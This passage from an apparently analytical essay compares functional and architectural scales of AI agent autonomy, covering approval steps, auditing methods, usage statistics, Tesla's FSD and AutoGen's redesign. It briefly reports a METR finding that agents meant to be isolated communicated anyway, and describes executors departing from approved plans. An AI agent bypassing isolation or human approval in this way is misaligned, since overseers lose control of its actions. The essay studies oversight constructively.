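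Compressing the record into one score would make it easier to read but would discard most of the information. ARC scores twelve aspects of risk from 1 to 3, including how far an agent can reach and whether people can reverse its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers. Of the 3¹² = 531,441 possible combinations of scores, all but 2¹² = 4,096 contain a 3, so 99.2 per cent lead to the highest tier. Real agents won't be spread evenly over these combinations, but an engineer can't tell from the tier whether the problem is long-term memory or an irreversible payment. ARC's cautious rule suits a warning, but the tier doesn't replace the individual scores.

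The drawback of a simple level is that many buyers will read it and skip the record, and some will take "approver" to mean that the agent is safe. Keeping the level and the record in separate documents can't prevent this. The company could print the most serious fact from the record beside the level, such as that the agent can change live prices, but someone would have to decide which fact is the most serious.

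### Will makers provide the record?

Outsiders can use the record only if the maker lets them see it. Makers may want to withhold it to protect trade secrets. They also have a legitimate security concern, because a record that shows where untrusted text enters an agent could help an attacker.

ASTELD shows how a lack of access can limit classification. It relied on documentation and feature descriptions for the closed-source projects in its list. It gives changes on three axes for Tencent's version of OpenClaw, but for three other commercial versions it lists only features, such as WeChat integration or a focus on the Chinese market, and no categories. Documentation may be enough to fill in a few broad categories, but it is unlikely to show whether an approval screen displays the same command that the agent will run.

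One reply is that the maker could publish the level with a short summary of the build, and show the full record to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement. Carmakers already let approval authorities examine unpublished material, but they have to do so to sell the car. Agent makers would face no such requirement under a voluntary scheme.

Customers can put some pressure on vendors. IMDA suggests that they ask for disclosures about capabilities and data handling, and for logs of the agent's tool calls. If a vendor refuses, IMDA advises customers to consider building their own system or keeping the agent away from sensitive data. MSD takes a similar precaution by default, confining agents built into a vendor's product to that vendor's own system. MSD can then limit the damage an agent can do without knowing how it works.

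These replies are strongest for large customers. MSD has 75,000 employees and can probably get answers that a small online shop can't. The shop could deny a vendor's agent access to its release tool, but then it would have to release every repair itself, which is part of the job it wanted the agent to do.

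## Whether planning is a task or a component

An organization that publishes both an autonomy level and an architectural record has to decide which should cover planning. Planning, such as deciding that the invoices need checking before the release, is part of the work, so it seems to belong with the level. But engineers also call one piece of software in the planner–executor build "the planner", and a piece of software belongs in the record.

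Planning as a task is easy to confuse with planning as a component because they share a name. An agent can plan without having a planner, and a component called the planner can leave most of the planning to something else. Payroll is similar in that every company with staff has to do it, but not always through a payroll department. In a small firm the owner may work out the wages herself, while a larger firm's payroll department may only collect timesheets and forward them to an outside accountant.

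The difference matters for any scale that ranks agents by which layers of their software are automated. On such a scale, having a planner counts as evidence of who does the planning, which is sound only if the agents that have a planner are the same ones that do their own planning.

### Dividing the work without dividing the software

Sheridan, who had helped draw up the ten-level scale for undersea machines, later worked with Parasuraman and Wickens on *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), which distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The payment agent might collect and analyse the error messages by itself, offer the employee three patches to choose from, and apply her choice automatically.

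The four functions follow a simple account of how people process information, and they aren't modules of the system. One language model could perform all four, or a dozen programs could perform the first together.

The telecom industry uses a similar list to grade networks. Running a mobile network means watching a huge number of masts and links, finding faults and adjusting settings, and operators want software to do more of it. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), a specification from the European telecom standards body, sorts the work into five categories:

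- **Intent handling:** turning an operator's goal into detailed instructions, and checking whether the network has met the goal
- **Awareness:** collecting and cleaning data about the network
- **Analysis:** finding or predicting problems and recommending remedies
- **Decision:** choosing which remedy to apply
- **Execution:** applying it

The level depends on who does the work in each category:

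| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Shared | Shared | Human | Human | Human |
| 2 | System | Shared | Shared | Human | Human |
| 3 | System | System | Shared | Shared | Human |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

TM Forum, an industry association, publishes the same division of work in its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024). The levels are still in use and spreading. Hill's *Driving the Optical Networks towards Higher Autonomous Network Levels* (2025) describes a new ETSI report that applies levels 0 to 5 to fixed networks, and TM Forum's *Scaling to AN Level 4 to unlock network value* (2026) reports that operators are still working towards Level 4.

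None of ETSI's five categories is called planning, but it divides network optimisation into ten tasks, and at least three of them involve what an AI engineer would call planning. Deriving control instructions from the operator's goal belongs to intent handling, working out possible adjustments belongs to analysis, and choosing among them belongs to decision. At Level 3, a human derives the instructions, while human and system share the analysis and the decisions. Such a network's planning can't be classed as simply automated or not, but the table still shows who does each task.

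ETSI's specification also allows the system's share of the work to come from machine learning, fixed rules or some other mechanism. It has a separate dimension for where the mechanism runs, such as in a single piece of equipment or in a program that coordinates several parts of the network. The separation isn't complete, because ETSI lets the greater difficulty of automating a wider part of the network affect the level of the network as a whole. The International Telecommunication Union's *Framework for evaluating intelligence levels of future networks including IMT-2020* (2020) likewise covers its evaluation method and its "architectural view" in separate chapters.

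TM Forum is less consistent. Its table only shows whether people or the system do each kind of work, but its written definitions also name techniques. A Level 2 network works through "statically configured rules", a Level 3 network through programmable policies, and a Level 4 network through "AI modeling and continuous learning". If an operator wrote rules so thorough that ordinary software could do everything the table requires at Level 4, the network would qualify under the table but not under the written definition. TM Forum may well be right that nobody can reach Level 4 without AI in practice, but that is a prediction about engineering, which a functional definition doesn't need.

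If a human, the system or both can do each of the five kinds of work, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible divisions. Combining the categories into one level leaves only six of these divisions in the table. The table has no row for a network in which software makes every decision and an engineer carries each one out by hand. Yet TM Forum expects some of this at Level 4, where engineers still visit sites to replace faulty hardware, though ideally only once per job, and it sets separate goals for on-site and remote work. Parasuraman and colleagues' approach would handle this case more directly because it has a separate setting for each function.

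Even the word "architecture" can refer to a division of an agent's work into functions. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a seven-module design for agents that run networks. One module contains a planning function, which takes a goal and a model of the network and computes how to respond to whatever happens next. But the modules are functions the agent must perform, and a developer may build them all as one AI model or as a mixture of AI and conventional software. An agent can therefore have a planning function without a separate planner in its code.

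### Why someone might count layers

An engineer who wants to base autonomy levels on layers of software could argue as follows:

1. An agent's work has layers, and each layer involves a different kind of decision. The upper layer decides which steps to take, and the lower one decides how to take them.
2. Decisions in the upper layer matter more.
3. Each layer of decisions corresponds to one component, so the planner decides on the steps and the executor only carries them out.
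4. Therefore, an agent with an automated planner is more autonomous than one whose planner is a human.

NVIDIA and Hugging Face don't rely on this argument, since their scales use control flow, but it is a natural one to make. Many organisations work roughly this way, with managers setting priorities and staff carrying them out, and a reader who mistook J3016's loops for a software diagram could get the same idea. The argument also gives a sensible answer in simple cases. If an employee writes out every step and the agent only types the commands, the employee has kept most of the control.

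The argument needs all three premises. If the third fails, for example, the engineer can count the components correctly and still be wrong about who decides.

### Four cases

In the first case, a human writes the plan and the executor decides what it leaves open. The employee gives the executor the same five steps that the planner began with. While correcting the amount, the third step, the executor finds that invoices use the same rounding function as the checkout. It can change the shared function, which will alter every future invoice, or write a new one for the checkout alone. The employee told it only to correct the fault, so the executor chooses.

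A layer-based scale ranks this agent below one with an automated planner, although the executor has made a decision with large consequences for the company's accounts. The boundary between planning and execution depends on how detailed the plan is. With the same software layers, the employee would still be the planner if she had written only "fix the failing test", which leaves almost every decision to the executor, or if she had written forty exact commands, which leave it none.

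Functional scales can have the same problem. Feng and colleagues' Level 1 leaves long-term planning to the user, so the employee who wrote a one-line plan could claim to be doing it. A definition avoids this if it names the decisions she keeps, such as whether a repair may change the invoices.

The second case is an executor that rewrites its planner's plan. Suppose the wrong total came from an update to an outside library, but the planner assumed the fault was in the shop's own code. The executor discovers the mistake, abandons the plan's remaining steps, restores the older version of the library and releases that instead. The plan that reached customers was therefore made by the executor, even though another component is called the planner. Shahriar and colleagues observe that dividing an agent's work among several components makes its overall behaviour harder to trace to any one of them.

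A defender of layers can reply that engineers should build the agent so that this can't happen. CaMeL is built that way, and the third premise is close to true there only because the design enforces it. A general scale for agents can't assume that every developer has done the same, so whoever assigns the level would have to examine the restriction as well as the component.

Third, a single-loop agent has no separate planner, and whether it plans depends partly on the definition. Shahriar and colleagues define planning as breaking a goal into an ordered set of sub-tasks, and note that simple tool-calling agents skip it. An agent that picks each step only after seeing the result of the last might never plan in that sense. It arguably does plan by Sifakis and colleagues' definition, since its model can always produce a next action in response to what has just happened. Under both definitions,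 the model rather than the employee decides what happens.

A scale that counts components could rank this agent below the planner–executor build because it lacks a separate planner, even though the employee has no more say over what the agent does. Or it could count the single model as both planner and executor because it does the work of both. The second option is more sensible, but it classifies the agent by its tasks instead of counting components.

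Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Sifakis and colleagues contrast modular driving systems, which they attribute to Waymo and Baidu, with systems in which a trained network turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. The second kind of car may have no component that plans manoeuvres, but it still has to decide whether to overtake.

In the last case, a low-level command does the worst damage. Every decision in the plan is sound, and the employee has read and approved it. The fourth step is to run all the tests, which need an empty list of orders. When the executor clears the list, it sends the command to the live shop instead of the test copy, and the shop loses its customers' orders.

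Sifakis and colleagues describe how network engineers upgrade equipment or change its settings by writing a solution with configuration scripts, reviewing it for errors, and then applying it to the live network. A mistake in the last step can cause an incident even if the solution passed review. The paper describes human engineers and gives no figures for how often this happens, so it shows that a good plan isn't enough but not how much of the risk lies in execution.

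The engineer could defend her second premise by saying that a bad plan matters more because it misdirects every step that follows, while a bad command is one mistake. This is a fair point about wasted effort, but the amount of damage depends on which tools the executor can use and whether anyone can undo its actions. A planner that can only write text may do less harm than an executor with access to the order list.

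Functional levels don't measure danger either. In the telecom table, the system already does all the execution at Level 2, and a wrong command during execution can cause an outage. But those levels only describe who does what, while the engineer's second premise ranks layers by importance. A scale that sorts actions by how critical they are, as the AAM/5C model does, handles the deleted orders better than one that sorts them by layer.

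### Two agents that behave the same

The four cases show that having a planner component is poor evidence of who does the planning. A thought experiment can isolate another reason a plan could still be worth having.

Suppose the shop tries two agents. The first writes a complete plan to a file before its first edit and then follows it. The second is a single-loop agent that never writes a plan. For any fault the shop gives them, both make the same tool calls at the same moments and release the same patch, and the employee reads a report afterwards. Real agents would rarely match so closely, because a plan written in advance seldom covers every surprise.

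Someone who classifies agents by function will call the two equally autonomous. Both are at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, with the employee as an observer. The file doesn't change what she must do or can prevent.

Someone who classifies them by architecture will answer that the file offers a place to intervene. An engineer could write a short program that reads it and stops the run if the release comes before the invoice check. She could also have the agent wait until the employee has approved the plan. The second agent's full course of action doesn't exist in readable form before its first edit. The engineer would first have to make the model write a plan and then make the rest of the agent follow it, which amounts to building a different agent. If autonomy is about human control, it seems odd to put an agent that people could easily bring under control at the same level as one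 that they couldn't.

Those who classify by function have a good reply, which depends on whether the employee can use the opportunity. If she can open the plan file and stop the run before the first edit, she has a power over the first agent that she lacks over the second. That power is part of her role, and a functional description can include it without mentioning a planner. It is therefore wrong to describe the two agents in the example as leaving her the same role. If she can't open the file, or if the agent releases the patch two seconds after writing it, the plan gives her no control.

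I find no way for the architectural side to escape this where the employee's own opportunities are concerned.

 

The opportunity may belong to someone other than the user, though. If only the shop's engineer can read the plan file, the employee's role is the same with both agents, but the engineer's role differs. Feng and colleagues describe only the user, so their level would not reflect this difference. A functional scale could describe the engineer's role too, but the same agent would then need a second level.

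A real opportunity to intervene doesn't always change the level. Feng and colleagues' Level 5 observer already has an activity log and an off switch, so adding a readable plan with a stop button would probably leave her at that level. Letting her edit the plan would make her more like a collaborator. ETSI gives human-reviewed decisions the highest authority at every level, including Level 5, where the system does all the work. On that scale, a system can be fully autonomous even if a human can overrule it, because the level depends on who performs the tasks.

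The rejoinder is weakest for opportunities that nobody has yet. Suppose no one at the shop can read the file, but an engineer could put it on the employee's screen in an afternoon. A functional level correctly omits this possibility, because nobody's role includes reading the file today. The shop would still want to know about it before choosing between the two agents, and could learn of it only from a description of how they are built.

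People can intervene by editing a plan only if the edit changes what the agent does, so that description has to cover more than whether a plan exists. If the executor can depart from the file, the employee might delete the release step and still find the new price live the next morning. Codex's planning tool raises this concern because the model, running in a single loop, still chooses every step after writing the plan.

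### What each side can keep

Proponents of functional classification can keep their main claim that an autonomy level should depend on who does the work and who can stop it, but they can't treat "planning" as one task that either the user or the agent performs. The telecom levels avoid this problem, at least within one industry, by dividing the work into smaller tasks. A general scale for agents would have to specify which decisions the user keeps and whether an unused power to intervene counts towards the level.

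Supporters of architectural classification cannot generally infer a higher autonomy level from an automated planner. The inference still holds for agents like CaMeL, whose engineers have made the plan binding. In those agents, the component that writes the plan determines which steps are possible, so a human who took its place would gain real control. Supporters can also keep their point about intervention, since two agents at the same level may differ greatly in how easily a company could add a check.

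In the shop's two documents, the level would then state that the employee makes decisions such as whether a repair may change the invoices. The record would state whether the agent writes a plan before acting, who can read that plan, and whether the executor can depart from it.

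## Whether an auditor can check the level

Suppose the online shop's insurer sends an auditor to check the shop's two documents. According to the public level, an employee approves every edit and every release. According to the architectural record, the agent is a single loop with a limit of 60 tool calls. The auditor has to find out whether both statements are true of the agent running today. A scale is auditable to the extent that an outsider like her can do this.

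Architectural scales seem easier to audit. An auditor can read the orchestration code, but she can't see whether the employee is paying attention or what the maker intended, and J3016 assigns levels by design intent. But the code also includes part of the employee's role, such as the pause before a release, and reading it won't reveal the many agent choices that developers leave to the model.

The auditor has four kinds of evidence to work with:

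| Evidence | What it can show about the user's role | What it can show about the build |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's declaration | Which role the maker intends | Whatever the maker chooses to disclose |
| Code and settings | Whether the agent has to wait for the user, and before which actions | Which steps the developer fixed, which tools exist and what limits apply |
| Test runs | When the agent asks for help, and whether it can go on without an answer | Which steps the agent took in the cases tested |
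| Records of use | What users approve, answer and interrupt | Which tools ran and in what order, if the log covers whole sessions |

### What makers declare

A declaration is the easiest evidence to get and the most direct evidence of what the maker intended. It proves little by itself, because the shop may be wrong about its own software or may want a lower premium.

Public declarations about agents also have many gaps. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of the 30 agents in their index, or 1,350 in all, and found nothing for 227 of them (17 per cent). The gaps were most common in entries on safety and on how agents identify themselves and behave on the web. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were empty. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 per cent replied at all, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

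Information about autonomy was easier to find. But the entries describe the most capable version of each product that a customer could readily configure, and the insurer wants to know how this customer configured it. Staufer and colleagues also recorded "none found" separately from a confirmed "none". If a vendor publishes nothing about an off switch, the auditor can't conclude that there isn't one.

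### Reading the code without running it

Cihon and colleagues tested whether people could grade an agent's autonomy from its code alone. This is cheaper than running the agent and can't cause harm during the test. They graded applications built with the AutoGen framework on five attributes:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
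| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Runs in a container, so it can't directly alter the machine that hosts it | Can reach both the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | The developer set the order of interactions in advance | Flexible, but with a limit on the number of interactions | Flexible, with no limit |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
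| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Orchestration is an architectural attribute and human involvement is a functional one. The other three aren't clearly either, since they cover what the agent can do, what it can reach and what people can see of its work.

Three researchers graded ten applications, five of them popular projects that depend on AutoGen and five chosen because they were significant in some other way. For most attributes, the researchers looked for a particular setting. For human involvement, they used AutoGen's parameter for human input, whose three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", correspond closely to the three grades. For orchestration, they looked for a limit on rounds of conversation or on automatic replies.

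### How far the three readers agreed

If three people grade the same application, some agreement will come from chance. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this:

κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ)

P̄ is the observed agreement, the average share of rater pairs who gave the same grade. P̄ₑ is the agreement expected if the raters had assigned grades at random, using each grade as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

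Three raters form three pairs. If all three agree on an application, the share of pairs that agree is 1, and if they split two to one, it is 1/3. Suppose they agree on seven applications and split two to one on the other three. Then P̄ = (7 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.8. If they used the three grades equally often, P̄ₑ = 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.70.

Now suppose they had the same splits, but 80 per cent of their grades were "higher" and 20 per cent were "middle". Chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38. The raters agreed just as often, but kappa is lower because most of the grades were the same. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, a study of how observers grade animal welfare, found this effect with three raters and three grades, the same numbers that Cihon and colleagues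 used.

Across all five attributes, the three researchers had a kappa of 0.64. The table gives the results for each attribute, with the number of applications that received each grade by consensus. The last column gives an estimate of the raw agreement, calculated backwards from the kappa formula. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the individual raters used the grades in the same proportions as the consensus.

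| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Human involvement | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 | 84% |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 | 78% |

The low kappa for actions therefore looks much less alarming. The raters may have agreed about actions nearly as often as about orchestration, but scored badly because eight of the ten applications belonged in the same grade. Some of the disagreement still had a real cause, because developers can give an agent new abilities through custom tools or a second framework, and a reader who checks only the AutoGen settings could miss them.

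For observability, the raters found it hard to separate logs that help a developer from information that a user could understand. The paper also states that no system received a lower score on this attribute, but its results give five systems one. The discussion of logs that follows suggests that the team meant the higher score, which no system received.

### What the study shows about function and architecture

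The raters were almost as consistent about human involvement as about orchestration, so the study does not support the idea that auditors can check only architecture. The gap of 0.02 between the two kappas is too small to be meaningful, because with ten applications, one rater changing one grade could move either kappa by about 0.1.

They probably did well on both because AutoGen has a named setting for each. The shop's auditor could check the pause before a release in much the same way if the shop's code had such a setting. In an agent built without a framework, she might have to read thousands of lines of code to find out whether the pause covers every route to the release tool.

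Both grades are also coarse. The orchestration grade depends largely on whether there is a limit on interactions, so a single loop and a planner–executor build with similar limits could get the same grade. The study therefore doesn't show that readers can reliably tell those two designs apart. The human involvement grade can't distinguish between Feng and colleagues' collaborator, consultant and approver. Cihon and colleagues raise the related question of whether an agent that needs approval for each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

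Agreement between auditors doesn't show that they have the right level. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes reliability, meaning that different raters get the same result, from validity, meaning that the result captures what the study set out to measure. Three auditors who read the same setting will agree, but all three will be wrong if that setting doesn't determine what the user does.

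In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" consult the user may carry on after a delay if its developer gave it an automatic reply. One agent in a system may also talk to the user while many others work without involving them.

Two of the ten applications show how hard it is to grade a system when only some of its sub-agents involve a human. Cihon and colleagues describe both Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRAG, which reasons over data, as having one sub-agent that involves a human and others that carry out the work without one. Yet the consensus was that Dream Team never consults the user and that GraphRAG always does. This may be because the human is a fallback in some of these arrangements and the main source of input in others. But the published scoring rules assign mixed settings the middle grade, and neither application received it.

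The figures should also be treated with caution for statistical reasons. Cihon and colleagues call their overall agreement "substantial", a common label for kappas above 0.6, but Zapf and colleagues warn against relying on general cut-offs because kappa depends on how common each grade is. They also advise giving a confidence interval, the range in which the true value probably lies. The smallest samples in their simulations had 50 items, five times as many as in Cihon and colleagues' study. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the grades. It treats mistaking "never consults" for "always consults" the same as being off by a single grade, although the first mistake would matter far more to the insurer.

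### Certificates and tests with a user on standby

Feng and colleagues object that code can't fully show how an agent and its user interact, and they prefer to test this by running the agent. Their proposed autonomy certificates depend on such tests. A certificate would be a digital document that gives the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment.

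To get a certificate, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". Like a safety case, this is an argument backed by evidence, in this case that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a new version of the agent or the case. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's specification or environment changed.

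Even a purely functional certificate would lead an assessor to examine how an agent is built, because the certified level would indicate where to look for problems. For an agent at Level 4 or 5, Feng and colleagues suggest testing the components responsible for long-term planning more rigorously. For one at Level 2 or 3, developers might concentrate on the components that decide when and how to ask the user for feedback.

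Since capability benchmarks don't reveal the user's role, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help:

1. The testers choose a pass mark, T, such as completing 80 per cent of the tasks.
2. The agent works without help. If it reaches T, it is at Level 5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again while the user does what an approver would do, accepting or rejecting its proposals.
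4. If it still falls short, the user becomes more involved in each round, starting with the advice a consultant would give.
5. When the agent reaches T, the testers use a log of the user's involvement to assign the level.

The user can be a person or another AI agent. Placing an agent at Level 1 would take five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the testers expect and moving up or down from there.

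Feng and colleagues want to separate autonomy from capability, but this procedure measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its capability. Suppose the payment agent completes 62 of 100 repairs alone, 85 with an approver and 93 with a consultant. The same agent is at Level 5 if the pass mark is 60, Level 4 if it is 80 and Level 3 if it is 90. A better model or an easier set of repairs would also raise its level.

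The auditor can still use the first round to test whether the agent waits for approval. She can give it a repair it can finish, then leave its approval request unanswered. If the new price goes live anyway, the employee isn't an approver. If the agent stops, it has at least respected the limit once.

A certificate that sets a maximum level needs more than this, because it covers every run. Suppose the agent waits for approval in all 300 of the auditor's tests. She can then be 95 per cent confident that it fails to wait in less than about 1 per cent of similar runs, since an agent that failed more often would probably have been caught. A shop that releases 1,000 repairs a year could still release up to about ten without approval. The auditor can reduce this doubt by checking in the code that the release tool refuses every call without an approval, then testing that the refusal works.

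Test runs reveal less about architecture. If a fixed workflow and a single loop took the same steps in every test, the auditor couldn't tell from the steps which was which. She would have to find a case where the loop does something the workflow can't, such as going back to open another file.

### What happens once people use the agent

Records of use cover the real users and jobs that tests leave out. One large published set comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers complete sessions of Claude Code and 998,481 individual tool calls by other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models.

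| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time Claude Code worked before stopping | About 45 seconds |
| The same time for the longest 0.1 per cent of turns | From under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20 per cent for new users, over 40 per cent for those with 750 sessions |
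| Turns in which the user interrupted | 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions, about 9 per cent for more experienced ones |
| Tool calls by agents with at least one apparent safeguard | 80 per cent |
| Tool calls with a human apparently involved | 73 per cent |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8 per cent |

The first two measures are poor indicators of an agent's autonomy level. A faster model with the same freedom may finish the same work in half the time, and Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Still, the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that autonomy depends on more than capability. They became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

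Approvals and interruptions are better evidence of the user's role. Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Across all users, 32 per cent of interruptions were to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, which was the most common reason. Users who approve everything automatically but still step in like this don't fit any of Feng and colleagues' five roles well. The agent doesn't wait for them as it would for an approver, and they do more than switch it off, which is all an observer can do. Claude Code also required approval of each action by default at the time, so some of the change with experience may just be users changing the settings to suit themselves. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, and the pattern may now be different.

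When Claude stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and asked them to clarify the request in 13 per cent. Both treat the user as a consultant. It asked for credentials or access in 12 per cent and for approval in 11 per cent, which is closer to treating the user as an approver. One product can therefore put its user in several roles, and an auditor who looked at a single session could easily assign the wrong level.

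Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. For other companies' agents, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. An average over all of an agent's tasks could therefore hide the ones that nobody supervises.

These figures come from Claude's classification of the tool calls, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But the estimates could also miss some human involvement. If the shop's engineer reviewed each patch in a separate program, the agent would seem to Anthropic to be acting alone.

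Anthropic could learn even less about architecture, because it can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. It therefore didn't try to work out how customers had built their agents. The shop could give its auditor a complete log, and she could use it to reconstruct the approvals and the order of steps.

Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together, and that tests before release can't fully describe it. A level based on design intent, by contrast, doesn't change when a user stops paying attention. Anthropic also argues against rules that would require approval of every action. The evidence about experienced users gives this position some support, but Anthropic sells agents and has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

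### How a label can pass the check and still mislead

The first case is an employee who approves every patch. The code contains the pause, the agent waits in every test, and the log is full of approvals, so all the evidence fits the label "approver". To find out whether she reviews anything, the auditor could give another engineer a sample of the patches, without saying that she accepted them. If he would have refused a tenth of them, her review is poor even though the pause works.

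An architectural label can be just as uninformative. Suppose the shop's planner produces the same two steps for every job, "repair the fault" and "release the repair", and leaves the rest to the executor. The auditor will find a planner in the code and a plan in every log. She can test whether the planner matters by replacing its plan with a fixed sentence and running the same jobs again. If the agent releases equally good patches by the same kinds of steps, the planner had very little effect on how the agent worked.

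The third problem arises when a developer moves discretion from the code into the model. Suppose she changes the last stage of the fixed workflow so that it runs whatever script the model writes instead of releasing the top-ranked patch. The five stages still run in the same order, so an engineer who counts paths between them still finds essentially one. But the script could edit invoices, issue refunds or repeat an action a hundred times, so a reader who checked only the order of stages would miss the most important change.

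The same move can undermine a functional label. The orchestration code might pause for approval only when the model marks an action as consequential. An auditor searching the code would find an approval step, but the model's output would determine when the employee is asked to approve anything. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem for Level 4, since it may be hard for an agent to identify consequential actions. The auditor would have to run the agent on jobs with trivial and serious consequences and see which actions are sent to the employee for approval.

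An honest description of how a system was built can still be wrong about how it runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated. The shop's auditor should therefore test the limits in the architectural record as well as read them, for example by checking whether the agent can reach the live shop without using the release tool.

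## Whether a level survives a change of design

A year after the auditor's visit, the shop replaces its agent, which had a planner and an executor, with one that runs as a single loop. The employee is still supposed to approve every edit and every release. The insurer has to decide whether the level on last year's form still applies.

A scale is robust to the extent that its classifications keep their meaning through changes like this one. A constant level isn't enough, because a scale that put every agent at Level 2 would be unaffected by any redesign but also uninformative. A functional level should change when the user's job changes, but not when only the way the agent is built changes.

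### A car that lost its hand-written driving code

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. Tesla's engineers once wrote explicit rules for its driving decisions, but in 2024 the company replaced those rules with a neural network trained on video.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software stayed at SAE Level 2 when a neural network replaced its hand-written driving code. Tesla's *Important Safety Recall*, a 2023 letter to owners, describes the older software as "an SAE Level 2 driver support feature". The release notes for version 12, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, then announced a single network for city streets, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". The hand-written code remained in use on motorways until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).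 A year later, Tesla still characterised FSD as Level 2, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), in which NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of the software. In June 2026, the trade publication Land Line also called it Level 2 in *NHTSA investigates Tesla’s Full Self-Driving feature* (2026).

For several months in 2024, a car that left a city street for a motorway switched from one architecture to another, but the driver had to watch the road under both. A scale based on whether engineers or training had determined the car's manoeuvres would have put this one feature in two classes. The feature would have been reclassified again in the autumn, although the driver's duty stayed the same throughout.

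The evidence for the level is better than the evidence for the redesign. Tesla stated the level in a formal recall notice, and a regulator repeated Tesla's description in a public document. The account of the redesign comes mainly from Tesla. Outsiders can't verify how many lines of code Tesla deleted or whether some hand-written rules still limit what the network may do.

Tesla also chose the level, since under J3016 the manufacturer assigns it based on design intent. The level was therefore bound to stay the same as long as Tesla kept telling drivers to supervise. The case shows that a functional level can stay the same through a complete change of technique, but not that Level 2 was the right level before or after the change.

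The level also does not measure how well the software drives. According to a tracking website cited by Fortune, the distance between critical interventions in city driving rose from 21 miles to 40 between one set of releases and the next. Even if those figures are accurate, the driver's job stayed the same.

However, her job could become harder without the level changing, and NHTSA is investigating something close to that. The regulator estimates that 2.9 million vehicles have the software, and the document opening the investigation lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires. In some reports the car stopped at a red light and then drove into the intersection. In others it changed into an oncoming lane with little notice to the driver. NHTSA wants to know whether such manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning that they happen too suddenly for her to prevent them.

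The investigation covers both the "Beta" and the "Supervised" versions of FSD but doesn't compare them, so it can't show that the network made supervision harder. In a separate information request, NHTSA likewise treats every version as one partial automation system and takes its definition of the dynamic driving task from J3016. But NHTSA has said it will also consider updates that affect how FSD obeys traffic laws, and for that it needs a history of the software, which the level doesn't provide.

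Conversely, the level could change while the network stayed the same. If Tesla designed the same software to drive in one city with no human fallback, the feature would be Level 4 there.

### AutoGen replaced the settings that reviewers read

The agent framework AutoGen is a closer test. Cihon and colleagues listed the exact settings they looked for in its code, and Microsoft has since redesigned the framework and then released a successor.

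AutoGen 0.4 came out in January 2025. Microsoft's *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4* describes it as a "from-the-ground-up rewrite". According to Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4*, the company rewrote it because users had struggled with the old architecture and an inefficient programming interface, and had few ways to debug an agent or intervene in its work. In October 2025 Microsoft introduced Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft library. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 of Agent Framework in April 2026. VentureBeat reports that AutoGen still receives bug fixes and security patches but no new features.

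The two migration guides, one for each move, show what happened to the settings:

| What reviewers looked for in version 0.2 | Version 0.4 | Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|
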